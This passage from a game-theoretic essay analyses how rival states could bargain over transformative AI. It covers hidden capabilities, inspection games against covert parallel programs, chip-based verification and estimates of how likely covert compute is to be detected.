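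Affordability is a more serious obstacle. If the prize were worth ten times the leader's annual national income, the leader would have to pay 27 to 31 per cent of that income every year, before it had the AI that was expected to bring in the wealth. The calculation also assumes that the follower keeps its 30 per cent chance of winning, but that chance will probably fall if the leader pays in money.

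As in Powell's model, a winner that dictates terms after the race would offer only about as much as the follower could still take by force. If the follower had a 5 per cent chance of reversing the result, the winner would offer about 5 per cent of the prize.

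## Private information about capabilities and the failure of bargaining

The models described so far mostly assume that both states know who is ahead and by how much. But states keep their most advanced work secret, so a leader often has to guess how close its rival is. If it guesses wrong, it may offer a share that the rival refuses, even though both would have preferred a deal with a larger share to no deal.

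### One offer to a rival of unknown strength

Suppose the leader makes one final offer and is certain to deliver the share it promises. The rival is either weak, with a 0.2 chance of winning a race, or strong, with a 0.6 chance, and only the rival knows which. A race destroys 20 per cent of the prize on average, and the loser gets nothing. Racing is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the prize to a weak rival and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to a strong one.

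A share of 0.48 is enough for either kind of rival and leaves the leader with 0.52. A share of 0.16 leaves the leader with 0.84 if the rival is weak, but a strong rival refuses it and races, which is worth only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the leader. With w for the probability that the rival is weak, the low offer is better for the leader when

0.84w + 0.32(1 − w) > 0.52,

or when w is above about 0.38.

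| Probability that the rival is weak | Leader's payoff from offering 0.16 | Leader's payoff from offering 0.48 | Chance of a race if the leader picks the better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 20% |

Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a state that makes a more generous offer is more likely to prevent a fight but keeps less for itself. If the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, the leader makes the low offer and half of all cases end in a race, although the leader would have given a strong rival 0.48 if it had known the rival was strong. A race is most likely when the leader is only just confident enough that the rival is weak to risk the low offer.

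With d for the fraction of the prize that a race destroys and Δ for the difference between a strong and a weak rival's chance of winning, the low offer is better when

w > d/(d + (1 − d)Δ).

If a race destroyed 40 per cent of the prize, the leader would gamble only if it were more than 62.5 per cent sure that the rival was weak. If a race destroyed 20 per cent but a strong rival's chance of winning were only 0.3, the leader would have to be more than 71 per cent sure.

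The low offer also has to be final. A weak rival with a discount factor of 0.9 would refuse anything below 0.43 now if it expected the leader to raise its offer to 0.48 next year.

### Why the rival cannot simply say how strong it is

If a rival could get a share of 0.48 instead of 0.16 by claiming to be strong, a weak rival would make that claim too, so the leader would learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement generally changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect.

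*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) finds that costless demands can be informative if both sides share the gains from avoiding conflict. In the example, the leader keeps all of those gains. A weak rival gets 0.16 whether it accepts or races, so it loses nothing by bluffing. If the states instead split the saved 0.2 evenly, a weak rival would get 0.26 and a strong one 0.58. A weak rival would then have something to lose, and it would not bluff if a demand for 0.58 succeeded less than about 24 per cent of the time and otherwise led to a race. High demands would then be believable, but the leader would have to refuse most of them despite knowing they were honest.

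A rival could make its claim to be strong more convincing by publishing test results, demonstrating its system or giving the leader's experts access to it. Fearon's condition for a convincing signal is that a weaker state might not be willing to send it. Here a weak rival would gain 0.32 by passing for strong, so a demonstration is convincing if the losses from faking it would exceed that gain. But a strong rival has no reason to accept losses from even an honest demonstration if the leader will then offer exactly 0.48, which the rival can get by racing. The leader gains 0.20 from avoiding the race and would have to give up part of that gain to obtain the proof. If honest demonstrations involved no losses and the leader offered slightly more than 0.48 in return, every strong rival would give one, and the leader could safely offer 0.16 to any rival that did not.

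However, proving its strength can also expose a rival to a strike. Suppose a successful strike would turn a strong rival into a weak one, so that the leader could offer 0.16 instead of 0.48. If a strike costs the leader 0.15 and has a 30 per cent chance of success, it is not worthwhile, because the average gain before the cost is less than 0.10. But a demonstration might also show the leader how the project works and where it is vulnerable. If that raised the chance of success to 80 per cent, the average gain would be 0.26 and the leader would strike. The rival would then expect 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.22, less than half of what it could get by staying silent and racing.

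Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe unsupported claims about either. Revealing how it planned to win might have been more persuasive, but would have made the plan less likely to work.

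### The limits of any bargaining procedure

A more elaborate procedure than a single offer may not solve the problem. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that in ordinary trade, if a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without outside money can guarantee that every mutually beneficial sale takes place.

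Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, apply the same approach to war, where both sides know that some deal would be better than fighting. They rely on the revelation principle, which states that any result of a bargaining procedure could also come from one in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such honest procedure can guarantee peace, no procedure can, however many rounds or mediators it involves. Either side may still reject the final settlement and fight after considering what the settlement reveals about the other.

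If states know the odds of victory but not each other's costs of fighting, they can always avoid war by dividing the prize according to those odds. But any procedure that guarantees peace must give a state that is very willing to fight the same expected share as a reluctant one, because otherwise the reluctant state would imitate the willing one. A state can therefore gain from being more willing to fight only by accepting some risk of war.

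Hidden strength is a harder problem because a deal that rules out a race has to satisfy the strongest possible rival, and every weaker rival can claim the same terms. In the example, the rival must get at least 0.48, whatever its strength. The leader must get at least what it expects from racing a rival of unknown strength, which is 0.32 + 0.32w. The prize is large enough to cover both shares only if w is at most 0.625.

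At even odds, any fixed share between 0.48 and 0.52 would avoid every race. An arbitrator could impose such a share and prevent the race that the leader risks with its low offer. The leader would object, because it expects 0.58 from making the low offer and at most 0.52 from the fixed share. Some bargaining failures that seem to result from private information therefore also depend on which side can dictate the offer.

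When the probability that the rival is weak is above 0.625, Fey and Ramsay's result applies, and no voluntary procedure can guarantee that the states avoid a race. Fey and Ramsay note that a third party could make a guarantee possible by paying a subsidy. If the rival is weak with probability 0.8, the minimum shares that the two sides require add up to 1.056 times the prize, so the subsidy would have to be about 6 per cent of the prize. Even without a guarantee, a race can be unlikely. If the leader is 95 per cent sure that the rival is weak, the low offer fails only one time in twenty.

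Agreement is even harder when both states keep their strength secret. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and equally matched states have even odds. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength expects to win 65 per cent of the time. If racing destroys 20 per cent of the prize, it expects to get 52 per cent of the original prize by racing. Two strong states would therefore need 104 per cent of the prize to satisfy them both, and no bargaining procedure can rule out a race in this example unless racing destroys at least 23 per cent of the prize.

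### Revealing information on conditions

A rival that fears a strike might reveal its strength if the leader first committed not to exploit the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study computer agents that are transparent to each other and can make commitments that depend on each other's. They add a device that lets an agent disclose private information only under chosen conditions. They prove a folk theorem, which shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, and give conditions under which the agents can avoid all waste without a mediator. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), explores cases in which conditional disclosure makes full cooperation possible but unconditional disclosure does not.

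In the example, the leader could commit not to strike and to give 0.53 to a rival that proves strong and 0.21 to one that proves weak. The rival's device would open its records only to a leader bound by those terms. Everyone would gain because no race takes place. Both kinds of rival would get 0.05 more than from racing, and at even odds the leader would expect 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.63, compared with 0.58 from the low offer.

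A government's decision rules cannot be read like a computer program's code, and a leader could still order a strike after seeing the records. The records must also be genuine and complete, and checking this would require inspectors or another way to detect a hidden AI project. An automated system that reported only whether the rival was strong or weak might be safer than full access, because it would give the leader less help in planning an attack.

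### Information and the risk of disaster

Knowing more about a rival's capability can help the leader offer the right share, but it can also make both sides less careful if the race continues. Armstrong and colleagues compare three versions of their race model, in which teams can trade precautions for speed. In the safest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of two teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(2e), capped at 1, where μ is the highest possible capability and e is enmity. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e), with the same cap, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between the two teams' capabilities.

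Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Highest capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner is possible only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the top two teams are close, whether they are weak or strong. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, this happens once μ exceeds about 1.67. The last row of the table shows the exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge,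 although total ignorance is safer than either.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the pattern as two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Which effect is larger depends on m, which measures how decisive a small lead is. In their example with an enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As m falls and luck matters more, close rivals who know each other's capabilities soon become more careful, because cutting corners no longer secures victory. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

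Openness would therefore be safer early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and more dangerous near the end, when a little extra effort might decide the race. This is a problem for negotiators, because the leader may most need to know its rival's strength when a breakthrough seems close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up competing. But American officials could not see the real numbers, overestimated them and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, Sputnik's launch publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its own first satellite four months later. South Africa built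 nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race. These cases fit the two effects but are a weak test of the model. In the missile race, for instance, the Americans were badly mistaken, whereas states in the model start with accurate beliefs about how capabilities are distributed.

Sharing the prize can reduce the danger of learning that the race is close. If the loser would otherwise get nothing, the share it must receive for complete safety rises from one third at a gap of 0.5 to 0.47 at a gap of 0.1. A test that reveals a narrow gap therefore makes the race more dangerous unless the states are ready to agree on a more equal split.

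### Joint ownership when beliefs differ

Two states may also disagree about the odds without either bluffing. In Fearon's $100 dispute, a state certain of victory values war at $80 after its costs. If both states are certain, no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Milder optimism has the same effect in a race. If two equally matched rivals each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and racing destroys 20 per cent of the prize, each demands at least 56 per cent of the prize and rejects an even split.

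Fearon argues that fully rational states would disagree like this only if they had different information, and that they could then both gain by pooling it. An explanation of the disagreement must therefore include their reasons for hiding information. Governments may also be misled by national pride, or interpret the same complicated evidence differently, and in those cases pooling information might not end their disagreement.

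In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show how a jointly owned AI system could make use of such disagreements. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even split.

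They prove in general that if no other policy for the system could make one owner expect a better outcome without making another expect a worse one, the weight the system gives to each owner's interests must change over time in proportion to how well that owner's beliefs predicted what the system observes. The weights stay fixed only if the owners agree about the world.

Suppose the two optimistic states disagree because they back different technical approaches, and each is 70 per cent sure that its own will work first. A joint project could promise 65 per cent of the benefits to the state whose approach proves right and 35 per cent to the other. Each would expect 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.56, as much as it expects from racing. An 80 to 20 division would be worth 0.62 to each, so joint ownership is possible even though both states would refuse an even split.

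Critch and Russell note that the owners must still be willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their disagreements. A state that lost the bet and was left with 20 per cent might prefer to resume racing or to attack. Repeated bets can also concentrate control. Suppose the owners start with equal weights, and one gives each of ten events a 60 per cent chance while the other gives each 40 per cent. If all ten happen, the first owner's interests will count 58 times as much as the second's. A guaranteed minimum share would protect the loser but weaken the bet that attracted both states.

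The theorem also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes. It can help when owners still honestly disagree after discussion, but not when a state exaggerates its confidence to get better terms.

### Wars with little left uncertain

Powell objects that private information explains some wars poorly. In the standard bargaining models, a state that knows what its opponent requires always prefers to concede it, however much that is, because war would waste part of the prize. Yet Britain became more determined to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, there was no way of accommodating him. Private information also has trouble explaining long civil wars, since both sides usually understand each other's strength and determination after a few years of fighting.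 Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years.

Powell does not deny that uncertainty mattered in the 1930s, when Britain and France made larger and larger concessions hoping to satisfy Germany, but he argues that removing uncertainty may reveal a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, likewise argues that uncertainty and commitment problems could each cause a pre-emptive war, but that commitment problems matter more.

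The opening example gives the same result if the leader's promise has only a 40 per cent chance of being kept. A weak rival would accept a promised share of 0.4, but a strong one would need 1.2, which is more than the whole prize. While the leader is unsure of its rival's strength, it can offer 0.4 and hope the rival is weak. If it learns that the rival is strong, no offer will work, and it has to make its promises more reliable or prepare for a race.

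## Inspection and covert parallel programs

A follower that has joined a shared project could collect its share while secretly running its own project. If nobody finds the secret project, the follower has a chance at the whole prize and still keeps its share if that project fails. Inspections can deter this, but inspectors cannot be everywhere, and a government can choose where and when to cheat.

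### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s. Melvin Dresher analysed it for RAND in 1962, Michael Maschler extended the analysis in 1966, and Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir later surveyed the field.

In the simplest version, a member of the joint project chooses whether to comply or cheat while the leader chooses whether to inspect. Suppose the member's share is 0.3 and a covert program has a 20 per cent chance of winning the whole prize. An inspection costs the leader 0.02 and always finds a covert program, in which case the member loses its share to the project's other members. (If the leader kept the forfeited share, it would have a reason to invent violations.) A member that cheats and escapes inspection can expect 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Leaving disaster risk aside, the payoffs are:

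| | Member complies | Member cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Leader inspects | Leader 0.68, member 0.30 | Leader 0.68, member 0 |
| Leader does not inspect | Leader 0.70, member 0.30 | Leader 0.56, member 0.44 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the leader always inspects, the member complies and the inspections are wasted. If the leader stops inspecting, the member cheats and the leader wants to inspect again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random. The leader inspects with probability 0.14/0.44, or 32 per cent, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the member. The member cheats with probability 0.02/0.14, or 14 per cent, which makes inspecting and not inspecting equally good for the leader.

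A harsher penalty reduces the inspection rate that the leader needs. If a member caught cheating also suffers sanctions worth 0.3, the rate falls from 32 to 19 per cent. The member still cheats 14 per cent of the time, because that figure depends only on the leader's payoffs, and the drop in inspections cancels the extra deterrence. Halving the cost of inspections reduces the cheating rate to 7 per cent.

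Maschler showed that the inspector can do better by announcing its inspection rate and sticking to it. If the leader commits to inspecting slightly more than 32 per cent of the time, the member's best response is to comply every time. The leader's payoff rises from 0.68 to about 0.69, and the member still gets 0.30. The leader should announce only the rate, since a member that knew the dates could cheat between them. The member must also believe the commitment, because a leader sure of compliance would rather save the cost of inspecting. An independent inspectorate with its own budget, choosing its targets by lot, would make the announced rate more credible.

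Dresher's version has several periods and a limited number of inspections. Suppose there are two periods, one inspection and at most one violation, and that the inspector gains 1 by catching a violation and loses 1 by missing it. The inspector should use its inspection in the first period only a third of the time, because an unused inspection still deters cheating in the second. The member cheats in the first period a third of the time, and otherwise waits and cheats in the second only if the inspection has been used. It cheats successfully 44 per cent of the time and gets caught 11 per cent of the time. A treaty that allows a small fixed number of inspections can therefore be weak even if each one is perfectly reliable.

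### The share as a deposit

The member's share works like a deposit that it loses if inspectors catch it. Let c be the probability that a covert program succeeds if nobody detects it, and b the probability that inspectors detect it in time to stop it. If inspections happen 60 per cent of the time and find a program 80 per cent of the time, for instance, b is 0.48. A member that complies gets s. One that cheats gets nothing if it is caught, and otherwise wins the whole prize with probability c and keeps its share with probability 1 − c. Complying is at least as good when

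s ≥ (1 − b)(c + (1 − c)s), which means s ≥ (1 − b)c/(b + c − bc).

| Covert program's chance of success (c) | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 29% | 9% |

In the original example, the follower needed 27 per cent of the prize to join, and the leader would give up at most 38 per cent. If c is 0.2, a share of 27 per cent is also enough to keep the follower honest when b is above about 0.35. When b is below 0.25, even 38 per cent is too little, so the leader has to improve detection or abandon the deal. As in the conditions for a deal, the expected share, hs, has to reach the threshold.

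The formula assumes that a member caught cheating gets nothing. But the member might leave the project and race openly, which is worth as much to it as the 27 per cent share it needed to join. If the covert program is no more dangerous than the joint project, the share needed at c = 0.2 and b = 0.5 then rises from 17 to 39 per cent, just above the leader's limit. Even at b = 0.8 it is 30 per cent. Detection deters far less when the only punishment is a return to the race, so a deal is stronger if it also makes racing harder for a former member, for example by keeping its chips in another country.

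False alarms also make the deposit less effective. If an honest member has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly losing its share, the share needed to deter cheating at c = 0.2 rises from 17 to 20 per cent when b is 0.5, and from 44 to 62 per cent when b is 0.2. Inspectors who accuse members on thin evidence may therefore encourage cheating.

The leader can cheat as well. A leader that stands to lose 70 per cent of the prize, and whose secret program has an even chance of success, would comply if b were at least 0.18. A lower chance of detection is enough to deter the leader than the follower because the leader has more to lose. But the threat works only if somebody can take the leader's share away.

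### Shared knowledge and late detection

Joining the project can make the member better at cheating, because the member's scientists learn which methods work and which mistakes to avoid, and can use that knowledge at home. If this doubles c from 0.2 to 0.4, the share needed at b = 0.5 rises from 17 to 29 per cent. A project that shares money or access to models gives away less of this knowledge but is somewhat less credible.

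Better methods also shorten a covert program, which gives inspectors less time to find it. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each month, a two-year program has a 71 per cent chance of being caught before it finishes, while a six-month program has a 26 per cent chance. If c is 0.2 in both cases, the share needed rises from 8 per cent for the two-year program to 36 per cent for the six-month program.

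Inspectors who find a covert program too late to stop it can still punish the member if the program failed, though not if it succeeded. Suppose inspectors eventually find 90 per cent of covert programs but find only 30 per cent in time to stop them, and a program that is not stopped has a chance c = 0.2 of winning the whole prize. If late discoveries had no consequences, the member would need a share s of at least 32 per cent of the prize to stay honest. If a member whose program failed also lost its share when inspectors found the program later, 15 per cent would be enough. If inspectors found every program, but always too late to stop it, the member would be betting its share on a chance c of winning everything, so it would comply if s were at least c. A project that distributes its shares gradually and keeps looking for old violations can thus deter some cheating that it cannot interrupt.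 This helps little if c is high or if the covert AI might cause a disaster.

### Agreements that survive without monitoring

Some deals can work even if one side cannot check on the other at all. Stafford and Trager add hidden actions to their model, in which a leader shares older discoveries with a follower in return for restraint.

In the version with hidden research, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving discoveries, so it never falls further behind than it was at the start. It cannot profit from its own discoveries until it reveals them, because using them widely would expose the program. An accident would also expose the program and end the deal. If accidents happen in 10 per cent of periods, a ten-period program has a 65 per cent chance of being exposed by one, even without inspectors.

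In Stafford and Trager's numerical results, the follower sometimes gains from secret research, so the leader expects it and refuses to share. In other cases the follower prefers to comply even though nobody is watching, for example when transformative AI is probably many periods away, or when accidents are likely or very harmful. Even if secret research carried no risk of accidents, a follower might avoid it to save money, since it gets the leader's discoveries for free.

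The version with hidden discoveries reverses the problem. The follower cannot see when the leader has discovered something, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals instead of after each new one. But discoveries come at random, and an honest leader can run out. Suppose the leader starts one discovery ahead, has a 40 per cent chance of making another in each period, and owes the follower one every three periods. An honest leader then has about a 5 per cent chance of having nothing left to share when the second transfer is due. The follower cannot distinguish this bad luck from cheating, so the deal ends and both sides race. Such deals can still be worth making when basic discoveries are neither too rare nor too common, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of leading to transformative AI.

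These results show that perfect monitoring is not always necessary, but in each version only one side is unable to observe the other. Neither version tests a deal in which the follower can hide research and the leader can hide discoveries, which would be closer to the position of two secretive governments. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would require visible hiring and purchases. They also suggest that the ability to cheat a little could help by making followers more willing to join.

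### When inspection helps an attacker

More intrusive inspection would raise b, but it could also reveal to an enemy where to strike. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. If no level of transparency meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a verified limit.

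Suppose, as in the earlier sabotage example, that a strike is worthwhile if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. With a share of 0.3 and a c of 0.2, compliance requires a detection probability, b, of at least 0.32. If every ten-point increase in b adds five points to the chance that a strike succeeds, any b between 0.32 and 0.5 ensures compliance without making a strike worthwhile. If it adds ten points, no level of inspection does both. Raising the share to 0.4 would lower the required b to 0.23 and make an agreement just possible even then, so a more generous leader needs less intrusive inspections.

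This trade-off may be especially harsh for AI verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime that gathers all AI chips into monitored facilities, where an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. That makes rules easier to enforce, but it also means an attacker has only a few sites to target. An article in War on the Rocks adds that better AI analysis improves detection but also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. If a state responds by restricting what inspectors can see, the remaining doubts give opponents of the agreement a reason to demand still more access.

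Automated checks could let inspectors verify compliance while exposing less of a laboratory's work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI system could review a laboratory's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Inspectors would still need to be sure that the laboratory had submitted all of its code and had not fooled the reviewing system. The method also would not detect undeclared laboratories.

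### Guarantees built into chips

Another way to reveal less is to use the chips themselves to verify that their owners are following the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could certify what the chip had computed or block forbidden computations.

In the proposal's model of defection, let U be the value of winning compared with continued cooperation, D the disaster risk in a race, and w the first cheater's chance of winning. If losing is worth nothing, the agreement is stable as long as

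U(1 − D)w < 1.

Suppose a cheater has a 50 per cent chance of winning if its rival finds out early and a 95 per cent chance if not. The proposal's preferred values make winning worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating (U = 1.5) and put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent (D = 0.1). With these values, the agreement is stable if the chance of early detection is above about 47 per cent. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the chance has to be above 88 per cent. Raising the disaster risk to one third as well would lower that threshold to about 45 per cent.

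The proposal also gives a mistaken shortcut, that nobody would cheat if the risk D exceeds 1/U, however good the odds of winning. Setting w to 1 in the condition gives D > 1 − 1/U instead. The two thresholds are equal when U is 2, but when U is 4 the mistaken one is 25 per cent and the correct one is 75 per cent. The danger of a race therefore deters very ambitious states much less than the shortcut implies.

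Chips that only report violations keep w close to one half, but both sides still have many chips they could immediately switch to forbidden uses, so a breakdown could start an especially dangerous race. Chips that block violations prevent most cheating, but a state that found a way around the block would race while its rival's chips were still restricted. This could raise w far above one half, so stronger enforcement might make the agreement less stable if one side thinks it can bypass the block.

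The agreement would also need protection against tampering in the factory. The proposal recommends examining a random one in a thousand finished devices in detail. A state that slipped in 100 compromised devices would have about a 10 per cent chance of being caught, rising to 63 per cent with 1,000 devices and 95 per cent with 3,000. Sampling is therefore better at stopping a large secret cluster than the theft of a single model, which might take just one compromised device.

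### How likely is a covert project to be found?

Recent work on verification gives some idea of b, although most of it concerns individual sites and chips rather than whole projects. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on its building. They cite an automated classifier of satellite images that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a shipping container and looks much like any other air-conditioned container. They cannot rule out that a state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although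 they think the upper end would be difficult. Their figure of 10,000 rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. The best time to detect such a project would be during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

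Counting chips is an alternative to searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's more optimistic estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. This does not mean that b is 0.985, since a state that had hidden the other 1.5 per cent might escape detection for years. The estimate is reassuring mainly because of c. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

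Chip smuggling is a test of how many diverted chips governments and journalists notice today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. On the median estimate, outsiders had found evidence of about 45 per cent of the smuggled computing power. Inspectors with treaty rights should do better, but they would be looking for chips hidden by a government rather than by scattered traders.

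Research is harder to find than data centres. According to an analysis cited by Scher, about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work on a few chips fail at larger scales, and the benefits of several of the most important advances vary with scale. A covert team might therefore make progress unnoticed but need a bigger, more visible site to prove that its ideas work.

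People may be easier to find than small clusters. Scher suggests rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and short-notice inspections that a state cannot refuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds financial intelligence and tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to a covert project. If each of 200 people in a secret program had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a program of 20 people. As AI systems take over more of the research, covert programs will need fewer people, so detecting them through the people involved will become less reliable.

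*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a cheater will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system's chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 40 per cent in hidden ones, b is about 0.4. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. With b at 0.9 and c at 0.2, a share of 2 per cent would deter cheating. But the 90 per cent is a target, and AI has no material like uranium that every secret project must obtain in large amounts.

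The evidence is too thin for precise values, but rough ones show how the size of a covert program affects the share needed to deter it:

| Covert program | Assumed b | Assumed c | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 H100-equivalents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 10,000 to 100,000, well hidden | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9% |
| A few hundred or fewer | 0.1 | 0.02 | 15% |

The smallest program requires the largest share, even though it has the lowest chance of success, because a member can try it with little risk of losing its deposit. If a small program's chance of success were 5 per cent instead of 2, the required share would double to 31 per cent. Whether inspection can sustain a deal therefore depends heavily on how much computing power a decisive breakthrough requires, which nobody yet knows.

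## Unequal rivals and more than two parties

What each side could get without a deal affects both whether they agree and how they divide the prize. The sabotage example supposed that two states settle in the middle of the bargaining range, and *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives a reason to expect this. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If both sides value the prize linearly, each gets its outside option plus half of what the deal saves. This solution is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats identical players identically, ignores the units each side uses to measure its payoffs, and gives the same answer when unchosen options are removed. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, written the same year, Nash also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation itself.

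### Dividing the prize between unequal rivals

Suppose the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and the risk of a disaster that destroys the prize is 20 per cent in a race and 10 per cent in a joint project. Racing is worth 0.48 to the leader and 0.32 to the follower, and the joint project is worth 0.9 in total, so cooperating adds 0.1. If the two split that gain equally, the follower's expected payoff is 0.37, which requires a 41 per cent share of the prize. If the leader's chance of winning is 90 per cent, racing is worth 0.08 to the follower, and its share under the same rule falls to 14 per cent.

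The model can also allow the follower to strike. A strike lowers the follower's payoff by 0.06 and has a 50 per cent chance of returning the race to even odds. When the leader's chance of winning is 60 per cent, a strike adds 0.04 to the follower's expected payoff before that loss, so it isn't worthwhile. At 90 per cent it adds 0.16, which brings the follower's expected payoff to 0.18 after the loss, more than the 0.13 it would get from a 14 per cent share. With striking as its outside option, the Nash solution gives it 29 per cent.

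| | Leader's chance is 60% | Leader's chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's value from racing | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Follower's value from striking | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Smallest share the follower accepts | 36% | 20% |
| Largest share the leader offers | 47% | 38% |
| Nash solution | 41% | 29% |
| Proportional share | 40% | 10% |

The leader would refuse an equal split in both cases. Even at 60 per cent, half of the joint project is worth 0.45 to the leader, while racing is worth 0.48. A proportional split, in which each side's share equals its chance of winning, works at 60 per cent, but at 90 per cent it gives the follower only half of what it needs to refrain from striking.

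The follower's motive to strike grows with the leader's advantage only if a strike can undo most of that advantage. If a successful strike raised the follower's chance of winning from 10 to just 20 per cent, striking would gain the follower 0.04 and would not be worthwhile.

The Nash solution also favours the less risk-averse side. If the follower in the 60 per cent case had square-root utility, its share would drop from 41 to 28 per cent.

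### When each side would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when two unequal rival states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. In the formulas, a state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest, so one of the two still wins.

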